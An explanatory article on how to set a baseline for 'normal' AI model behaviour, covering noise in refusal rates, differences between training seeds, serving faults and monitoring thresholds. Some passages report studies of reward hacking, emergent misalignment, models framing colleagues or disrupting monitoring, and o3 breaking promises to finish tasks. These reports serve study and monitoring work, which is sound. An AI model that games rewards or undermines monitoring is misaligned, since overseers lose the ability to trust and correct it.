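# Defining anomalous model behaviour against normal variation from training runs and deployment contexts

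## What "normal" means for a trained model

Anomalous model behaviour is behaviour of an AI model that departs from a stated reference for what is normal. The idea comes from anomaly detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning used to find things such as fraudulent payments and damaged products. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and for AI models most of the difficulty is in defining normality. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its answers also depend on the software around it and the machines that run it. Training it again with the same data, objective, architecture, settings and number of steps would also produce a somewhat different model. A monitor for unusual behaviour has to allow for enough of this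 variation to avoid flagging ordinary differences, but not so much that it misses real faults.

### A fall in refusals, with four possible causes

A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant. Each week, its staff sample 100 requests that the model should refuse and count the refusals. The model refuses 92 one week and 86 the next.

The fall may be due to chance. Chance affects both which 100 requests the staff draw and how the model answers them, because a language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. (A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at zero the model always takes the most likely word.) If the true refusal rate were 89% in both weeks, a fall of six or more would still occur about one time in ten. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the randomness in the answers by sending 876 harmful prompts to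 four small models 20 times each, at four temperatures, without altering the models. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew more than one decision among refusal, partial help and full compliance. That range pools the four temperatures and so overstates the noise at any one setting, but even at temperature zero 5% to 12% of prompts drew more than one decision, partly because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

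A larger sample reduces this noise. If the staff had drawn 2,000 requests a week, chance would rarely move the rate by more than two points, so a six-point fall would need another explanation. We assume this sample size from here on.

The users may have changed. Suppose the model refuses 98% of plainly dangerous requests and 50% of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If copyright requests grow from an eighth of the sample to a quarter, the overall refusal rate drops from 92% to 86%, even though the model treats each kind of request as it did before. A gap between the two kinds is realistic enough. In Larsen's data, 45.9% of responses to copyright-related prompts complied fully, and 89.3% of those prompts counted as unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did.

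The company may also have changed how it runs the model. *Serving conditions* are the hardware, software, numerical precision, batching and sampling settings with which a model runs. Faults in them can alter a model's output even when its weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in the service that runs its Claude models. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the candidates. The company's regular evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.

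A change in *context* can have the same effect. Context is what a model receives in use: the prompt, the conversation so far, the tools, the type of task and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three product changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, and added a standing instruction to be brief. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. As in the invented case, the problem was hard to recognise at first, and Anthropic admits in both accounts that the early complaints were hard to tell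 from "normal variation in user feedback".

Finally, the company may have replaced the old model with a retrained one. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, which are fixed by a number called the *training seed*. Retraining with the same recipe but a different seed produces another *copy*, with different weights. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares seeds 42 and 123 for three recipes applied to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Copies trained with the same recipe differed by up to 4.1 percentage points in how often they refused political requests, and by up to 8.0 points in how often they refused harmless requests on a separate test. These are the largest gaps among 35 matched comparisons, so the typical gap was smaller, and two seeds are too few to show the full spread. Still, a difference of six points between two copies would not by itself show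 that anybody had changed the recipe.

Small tests make models trained with identical settings look more different than they are. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two such models whose refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points, but the test had only ten prompts, so the gap was two responses. With ten prompts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

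A copy differs from an *instance*, which is one running session of a model. If a thousand people chat with the assistant at the same moment, there are a thousand instances of one copy, all with the same weights. When only one of them behaves oddly, different weights cannot be the reason, so the investigator should consider its context, its serving conditions or chance. When a new copy behaves oddly, its weights could also be the cause.

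### Three references for "normal"

The four explanations call for different comparisons, all of which need a measure of spread. Suppose the refusal rate over four ordinary weeks was 91, 91, 93 and 93%. The mean is 92%, and each week is one percentage point away from it. The *variance* is the average of the squared distances from the mean, here 1. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, also 1, and is in the same unit as the rate. (Four weeks are too few for a good estimate, but enough to show the arithmetic.) A result one standard deviation from the mean is ordinary, but six would be very surprising.

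A model's behaviour can be set against other copies of its recipe, against the same model's own past, or against the same model in comparable contexts. With invented figures, a rate of 86% looks like this:

| Reference | Mean refusal rate | Standard deviation | Position of 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty copies of the same recipe | 89% | 3 points | 1 standard deviation below |
| The same model in earlier weeks | 92% | 1 point | 6 standard deviations below |
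| The same model in weeks with as many copyright requests | 87% | 1 point | 1 standard deviation below |

The same 86% is therefore unremarkable for a model trained with this recipe, highly unusual given this model's history, and unremarkable again given what the users were asking. Conversely, a model that has refused 70% of such requests every week since its release is normal by its own history but more than six standard deviations below the other copies. A monitor that compared the model only with its own past would never flag this fault, because it was there from the start.

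The third comparison concerns what the general literature calls a contextual anomaly. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) defines this as an observation that is normal in one context and anomalous in another, such as a 35 °C day in Germany, which is ordinary in summer but would be astonishing in winter. The survey also warns that some methods built to find single outlying points miss contextual anomalies entirely.

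Laboratory medicine has long used the other two references. A blood test result usually comes with a population interval, the range found in healthy people, but each person's values also fluctuate around their own set point. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* treats the personal interval as the ideal one. The two kinds of variation are called between-subject and within-subject, and *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* describes a statistic, the reference change value, for deciding whether two results from one patient differ by more than biological fluctuation and measurement error can explain. A patient's result can therefore fall within the population range and still mark a real change in that patient. In this analogy, copies of a model correspond to people, and a model's past weeks correspond to a patient's earlier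 tests. The analogy is weakest for the population range, because a laboratory can test hundreds of healthy people, whereas the developer of a large model may have only one copy.

The right reference depends on the question. An operator who wants to know whether a fixed model's behaviour has changed since last month should compare it with the model's own past behaviour, because including variation between retrained copies would make a change harder to detect. A developer who wants to know whether a new model differs from its predecessor by more than retraining would produce needs to measure how much retrained copies vary. A single odd response should be compared with trusted responses to similar requests.

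### Thresholds and the two errors

Once there is a reference, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the size of deviation above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the monitor measures how many points each week's refusal rate falls below its usual 92%, and the threshold is 2 points. If ordinary weeks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the monitor will flag about one ordinary week in 44. Each such flag is a *false alarm*. If a real fault lowers the true rate to 90.5%, the monitor will raise no alarm in about 69% of the faulty weeks, and each of those weeks is a *missed detection*.

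Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarms to about one in fourteen years, but the monitor then misses the fault in 93% of the weeks. No threshold removes both errors, and the choice depends on how much harm each does. A fault that lasts can still be caught in a later week, so delay matters too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) frames monitoring after release as the problem of detecting a shift away from a baseline soon after it occurs while keeping false alarms under control. It also notes that the shift may lie in the prompts, the model, the tools or the refusal policy, which is close to the list of possible causes in the invented case.

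### Unusual is not the same as harmful

This arithmetic doesn't determine whether the change is bad. If the six-point fall came from requests the model had been wrong to refuse, it is an improvement, though just as unusual. Suddenly answering gardening questions in rhyme is harmless, but it is anomalous by any of the three references.

Harmful behaviour can also be normal for a training recipe, in which case comparing a model with others trained the same way will not expose it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for small models fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, five times each with different seeds. Harmfulness scores varied most for a Llama model with about a billion weights, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A sixth copy scoring 0.78 would be typical of its recipe but still unsafe, since every fine-tuned model was substantially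 more harmful than the model it started from. An anomaly monitor only detects departures from the reference, so whether the reference itself is acceptable has to be assessed separately.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

The best survey of how far the people who run AI systems have such references comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought together 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and, at the largest, 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report is therefore a record of informed opinion up to mid-2025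 and contains no measurements of how well any monitor works.

It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure;
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws and directives;
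- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. The falling refusal rate, for example, belongs under functionality if the model changed, under operations if a server changed, and under security if attackers found a new way to word their requests. The staff would learn the category only after they found the cause.

The document says little about baselines. It lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an under-explored area, and reports that participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. It gives no method for computing either. Drift, a change in a system's inputs or performance over time, is listed as a known obstacle, and one participant asked how to detect that a model has become stale. The reviewers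 add that tracking performance over long periods is laborious and that correct labels for checking outputs often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist.

Even for something as simple as a refusal, the label can depend on the judge. When Larsen replaced one judging model with another, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision fell from 32% to 27.3%, although the responses were the same. If a company changed its judge between two weeks, that would be a fifth explanation for its six-point difference.

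The missing methods are not only statistical. Participants told Rao and colleagues that there were no standards to monitor against, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. One called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The document discusses variability in terms of a system that gives different results when asked to do the same task twice, and its list of gaps does not include differences between retrained copies. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has since planned further work on monitoring and logging for AI incidents, including a task group on monitoring and containing agents (models that act through tools).

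## How copies trained by the same recipe come to differ

Even tiny random choices can make one copy differ from another, because small differences between training runs tend to grow. The copies usually have similar average scores but can differ widely on particular behaviours, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Many of the behaviours that safety monitors track can vary this much between copies.

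### Where chance enters training

A training program shows the model a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, changes the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. The seed determines the starting weights and how the data is shuffled. For a language model, it can also affect which documents end up side by side. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) explains that its software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

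Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Every copy starts from the same weights, but chance can still make the copies differ. The training program shuffles the new data randomly and often adds new weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes little compute, the program leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called the adapter, some of which usually start at random values.

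Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation. The model generates its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Since the attempts are random samples, chance affects what each copy learns from.

Small differences between runs grow because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. Two runs that differ slightly after one step will compute slightly different updates at the next, even from the same batch, and this can continue for thousands of steps. Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement as is normally seen between two runs. Jordan (2024) replicated this result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Rounding differences on parallel hardware are about as small as a single-bit change,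 so even two runs with the same seed may produce different copies.

This sensitivity may explain why researchers have disagreed about which source of variation matters most. Of the earlier studies that Jordan reviews, two found that the starting weights had more effect than the order of the data, and one found the reverse. If almost any difference can grow to produce the full variation between runs, fixing one source may do little to reduce that variation while another remains.

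The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to show how this can happen in reinforcement learning. The model chooses among three strategies, two of which earn the same high reward. At each step, training pushes the preference for a strategy up or down in proportion to

(share of attempts that used the strategy) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategies A and B each earn 1, a third strategy earns 0, and the model starts out using A and B a quarter of the time each. In eight attempts it happens to use A three times, B once and the failing strategy four times. The average reward is 0.5, so the push towards A is 3/8 × 0.5, or about 0.19, and the push towards B is 1/8 × 0.5, or about 0.06. The model is now more likely to use A in the next eight attempts, which makes A more likely to be strengthened again. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began at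 the same point ended up with different strategies. The runs differed less with larger batches and smaller steps.

A variant of the toy model has an honest strategy that solves 80% of the tasks and a cheating strategy that always gets the reward. From some starting points, a calculation without sampling noise led to the honest strategy within the simulated training time. With sampling, some runs from the same starting points happened to try cheating early and settled on it. The toy models show that one recipe can produce both honest and cheating copies with the same data and reward, though Geodesic warns that they don't prove language models behave this way.

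### Many solutions to the same training problem

A neural network has many good solutions, and which one a training run finds can depend on random choices. Those choices matter little when a problem has a single best solution that every run reaches. For this reason, when Jordan trained a simple linear classifier repeatedly, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01%.

Suppose every dangerous request in a chat assistant's training data is in English, while the harmless ones are in many languages. One copy might learn to refuse all dangerous requests, and another to refuse only those in English. Both rules fit the training data perfectly and would do equally well on a test drawn from the same source, so the copies would differ only when someone makes a dangerous request in another language, such as Thai.

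*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of this problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Earlier researchers had studied such sets of models under other names. The paper's new claim was that such sets are a major reason models fail after release, and that developers overlook this because they treat models with the same test score as interchangeable.

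D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on damaged ones. Any two copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs, but to 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects shown in unusual positions and settings.

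The effect persisted with more data and a larger network. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger classifier, all from one pretrained model. The larger classifier was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy on photographs with altered contrast varied more between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8 for ResNet-50. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease behaved alike on images from the camera types in the training data but differed more on images from a new type.

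Faults caused by underspecification differ between copies because the training data do not determine which solution each copy learns. Comparing copies can therefore reveal these faults, but not faults that the recipe produces in every copy, such as those caused by flawed data. For example, skin-cancer classifiers have learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. If the training images reward that shortcut, every copy should learn it, and comparing them will not reveal the fault.

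A similar ambiguity arises in the training of recent language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model doing what its developers intend and one doing whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, they took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned each on invented documents claiming either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty. The rate at which a late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish its task was 87% after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. All the versions came from a single run, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity exists in a large model,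 but not whether a rerun of o3 would have resolved it differently.

### Why average scores hardly move

Jordan argues that most of the variation between copies is harmless. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test pictures. To check whether such gaps reflected real differences in quality, he split the test pictures in half. The quarter of copies that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

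The explanation is that copies make mistakes on different pictures. Some pictures are borderline, and chance in training determines which copies get them right. One test picture, for instance, was classified correctly by 36% of the copies. If these errors are independent of each other, a copy's score on a finite test will fluctuate even when all copies are equally good. Jordan's estimate of the real variance between copies subtracts that part:

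real variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test score − (1/n²) × sum of the variances of the single items]

Here n is the number of test items, and an item's variance measures how often copies disagree on it. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.15 points on the test set, but the estimated standard deviation in real accuracy was only 0.03 points.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simpler rule. The variance of the test score across copies is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items. The rule assumes that the copies hardly differ in real accuracy and that their pooled votes are well calibrated, meaning that when 70% of copies choose an answer, it is right about 70% of the time. A classifier with a 10% error rate on 1,000 items would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points between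 copies. A developer can calculate this from a single training run, but the first assumption rules out the kind of real difference that a safety comparison is meant to detect.

Jordan's data largely agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues, although their conclusions seem to differ. The variation among the 50 ResNet-50 copies on ordinary photographs was about what randomly scattered errors would produce, as Jordan would predict, but it was clearly larger on ObjectNet. Jordan found the same pattern when he tested 1,000 image classifiers. The variance in their real accuracy was at least six times as large on three test sets that differed from the training data as on the ordinary test sets. He calls this the more important of two exceptions to his conclusion.

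The other exception is unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which fell to 0.21 after he removed the variation due to the choice of test examples. The larger model's standard deviation fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the models. Shorter training also produced real differences. The true accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers that saw the training data four times, instead of 64, had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

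Even where Jordan's conclusion holds, it applies only to averages. Two copies can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many individual pictures. An operator who replaces one copy with another and compares them prompt by prompt should therefore expect many differences, even if the overall rate is unchanged.

### Pretraining a language model ten times

Van der Wal and colleagues tested whether the findings from the image experiments also hold for language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia, a family of open models, and carried out 45 new training runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers). Together with the existing run at each size, this made ten copies per size. Every run used the same data and lasted 143,000 steps. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the packing of the documents at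 once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the copies of each size, with two exceptions. The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

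At the end of training, κ between copies was about 0.5. On four-option questions, where copies that guessed evenly would agree 25% of the time, a κ of 0.5 means that two copies give the same answer about 62% of the time. κ was higher early in training, around 0.7 after 1,000 steps, probably because all the copies were giving the same wrong answers.

Gender bias results varied widely between copies. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes more from small, unreliable bias tests than from real differences in bias. Differences between copies on a safety test could likewise come more from the test than from the models.

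The two exceptions were copies of the largest model, with seeds 3 and 4. Their final accuracy lay more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with *loss spikes* (sudden jumps in the training error). The researchers also summarised the weights of every saved version of each run by statistics such as their size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the versions into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual transition out of it, and later fell back to an earlier state.

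These signs appeared long before the test scores dropped, which suggests that a developer could catch a bad run early. But so far the method needs at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final score reliably. State models fitted to three of the four smaller sizes also explained almost all the variation in final scores among the large copies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only ten large copies and the two outliers accounted for most of the variation.

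The outliers matter for anyone who wants to define "normal" from a few copies. Eight of the ten large copies were close together and two were far off, which is not the bell curve that a mean and a standard deviation suggest. If one run in five goes wrong in this way, a developer who trains three copies has about an even chance of seeing no bad run at all. The resulting reference would be too narrow, and an alarm threshold based on it would treat a fairly common outcome of the recipe as almost impossible. (One in five is itself a rough estimate. With two bad runs in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.)

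### How far apart the predictions lie

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because two copies can choose the same option with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that copies assign to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p and q are the probabilities from two copies, then

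KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The result is zero if the copies agree exactly and grows as q gives low probability to tokens that p considers likely.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. Copy A gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and copy B gives them 50% each. With logarithms to base 2, KL(A‖B) is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits, while KL(B‖A) is about 0.32 bits. Because the order matters, the designer of a monitor that uses KL divergence has to state which model is the reference.

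Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five of the ten Pythia copies at each size, using 4,662 tokens of English text. They averaged the divergence over pairs of copies and found four phases:

- Up to about step 16, all copies give every token nearly the same probability, so the divergence hardly changes.
- From step 16 to about 256, the copies rapidly become more alike, as they all learn how common each token is.
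- From step 256 to about 2,000, they move sharply apart. They are beginning to use the preceding text, and they do so in different ways.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time the models develop *induction heads*, components that help them pick up patterns from the text in front of them.

Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout these phases, even while the copies were growing less alike. A falling training error is therefore no evidence that two runs are becoming more similar.

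In the last phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The evidence for this effect of size covers only models up to 410 million parameters. The five copies at that size included seed 3, one of the two outliers, which may have made the large models look less alike than ordinary runs would be.

Convergence also depended on the token. Copies came to agree on frequent tokens, on function words such as "the" or "of", and especially on tokens that the finished models could predict very easily. They stayed further apart on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), and they ended up less alike on rare tokens than they were at the start of training. A monitor that averages over all the tokens in a response will therefore include many on which nearly any two copies agree. The copies differ mostly on the content words, which usually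 carry the part of an answer that matters for safety.

### Safety behaviour across reruns

None of the works discussed here compares the safety of the Pythia copies on the scale of these experiments, so the evidence on safety comes mainly from fine-tuning. The five Llama copies in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that went through their instruction data four times had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, measured as the share of 440 unsafe requests that each copy fulfilled. The copies answered at a temperature of 0.7, so the range reflects both differences between them and randomness in their answers.

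By a rough calculation, with 440 requests and a true score near 0.78, randomness in the answers gives each score a standard deviation of at most two points. Five such scores would typically span less than five points from this randomness alone. The observed span was nine points, but it was the widest among twenty combinations of model, dataset and training length, and the most extreme of twenty results is usually partly due to chance. The differences between copies remained at temperature zero, where they can come only from training.

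The content of the data affected harmfulness more than the seed did. Harmfulness rose far less when the Llama model was fine-tuned on its own answers to the instructions instead of the human ones. The recipe thus roughly determined how harmful the copies became, and the seed caused variation around that level.

Seeds appear to matter more when the behaviour is an indirect result of training. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens by fine-tuning 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds. Another language model scored 720 sentence completions from each fine-tuned model from 0 to 10. They measured the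 effect as how many points worse the insecure version scored than the secure one.

| Model | Parameters | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

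Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three models showed one with a single seed, and the other seven with neither. (The paper's text says six, but its table lists seven, which is what the total requires.)

The three mixed cases are weaker evidence of disagreement between copies than they appear. A significant result with one seed and a non-significant one with the other does not show that the two results differ significantly, and in all three models the effect had the same direction with both seeds. All five models in the table also had a larger effect with seed 200. This may be a coincidence, or the data order may be partly responsible if the seed fixed the same order for every model, but two seeds are too few to tell.

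Copies may also differ because they develop the same behaviour at different speeds, so a test at a fixed step catches them at different stages. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 of about 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. For most of the affected runs, stopping earlier avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill at the narrow task.

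When the two researchers used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. The misalignment test includes questions about harm and safety, so what the models learned from the medical data was close to what the test measured. This shows agreement between different models, not directly between copies of one model, but it suggests that the results for code were mixed partly because the effect was so indirect.

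An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learned *reward hacking* (getting the reward without doing the task) during reinforcement learning also became broadly misaligned. They gave four open models programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting a program exit with a success code before the tests ran.

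When the instructions described the loopholes but told the models not to exploit them, all four models still learned to do so under most training settings. When the models knew of the loopholes only from invented documents, both versions of the Olmo model cheated with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model cheated with either. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. Some tests produced severe cases, but rates were not high across all models and tests.

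Golechha and colleagues had to use other models and other data, and they corrected the misalignment tests, so their result may differ because the recipe differed, and it doesn't show that reruns of Anthropic's recipe would disagree. The paired seeds in their own experiment are better evidence about reruns. The smaller Olmo model had an overall misalignment score of 12.8% with the first seed and 10.0% with the second. However, the rates were 65% and 39% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, and 4% and 10% on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring, where the second seed scored higher. If each rate came from only 100 answers, chance variation in the answers could explain the six-point gap, but the 26-point gap would still be far too large.

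The same seed did not always produce the higher rate. In another version of the experiment, which combined the invented documents with the instructions, the rate on the test about framing a colleague was 44% with the first seed and 71% with the second. A developer therefore cannot assume that a seed that is safe under one recipe will remain safe after the setup changes.

### What separates stable behaviour from unstable

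No single experiment has compared all the likely reasons for these differences, but the existing results are fairly consistent. Copies are most alike in what the training data or the reward teaches directly, such as accuracy on familiar pictures, predictions of common words and, in the Olmo models, the cheating that earned the reward. They are less alike in behaviour that training doesn't determine, such as answers about damaged pictures or how a model that has learned to cheat on programming tests treats a colleague.

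Deliberate changes to the training data can also have larger effects than a change of seed. The two sets of documents that Højmark and colleagues used moved the rate of broken promises by 78 points, three times the largest gap between seeds in the Olmo experiment. The comparison is loose because the models and tests were different. The error bars on the o3 result also reflect only the roughly 300 answers behind each rate, not variation between fine-tuning runs. Still, an effect that large would be hard to attribute to the choice of seed.

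Jordan's classifiers also varied more when he trained them briefly or set the learning rate too high. Misalignment set in at different steps in different copies. It is safer to compare copies at several points in training, because copies that look different at one step may look alike a little later.

Model size has no simple effect on how much copies differ. Among the small language models, larger ones reconverged faster, but the only two outlier runs were also in the largest size group. Training on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so copies at that scale were alike in becoming misaligned.

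A monitor therefore needs a separate estimate of how much each measure varies across training reruns. A developer who finds that copies differ by a tenth of a point in accuracy has learned very little about how much they differ in refusing dangerous requests. The developer should measure refusals separately, on the kinds of input the monitor will see.

Training many copies of the largest models is rarely possible, and public data on reruns at full scale appear scarce. None of the experiments described here repeats a frontier model's full training. The largest set of pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention consists of ten copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, and its saved versions are not public. Schreiber and Goldstein worked with far larger models but repeated only the fine-tuning, with only two seeds. Developers of frontier models therefore have to estimate the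 spread from a few copies at best, or from substitutes such as the versions saved during a single run.

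## How one trained model varies in use

An operator who uses a single trained model does not have to allow for differences between training runs, because the model's weights stay fixed. Its behaviour still varies, partly because of how computers run it and partly because people ask it different things. The simplest case is the same prompt sent to the model repeatedly.

### Token sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

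pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 73%, and at 0.5 it has 88%. If the rest of the answer follows from the first word, the model refuses about three times in four at the higher temperature and nearly nine times in ten at the lower one.

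The program picks a token with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is determined entirely by a starting number called the sampling seed, which is separate from the training seed. A sampled answer is therefore repeatable if the seed, weights, context, sampling settings and arithmetic all stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

In Larsen's refusal experiment, the effect of the seed grew with temperature. Across five seeds, Llama 3.1 8B made more than one kind of decision on 5.1% of the harmful prompts at temperature zero and on 23.6% at temperature 1. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. A single answer from Llama matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

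Most prompts drew the same decision every time, which helps an operator who wants a steady measurement. If prompt i draws a refusal with probability pᵢ, and the model answers each of n fixed prompts once, the variance of the refusal rate is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

A prompt that the model always refuses adds no variation to the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. If the model always refuses 90 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 10 half the time, its refusal rate averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If testers instead drew 100 new prompts each week from a large pool with the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, because the number of borderline prompts would vary too.

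### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the sampling seed doesn't matter because there is no random draw. The model's token scores can still change slightly, because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order in which numbers are added.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in different orders. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change their results. A forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

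Each token's score results from a very large number of such additions. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the software groups the additions. The same prompt may then receive slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all public services give inconsistent answers. The company rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because a language model's usual calculations rarely include the kind of addition for which the finishing order matters.

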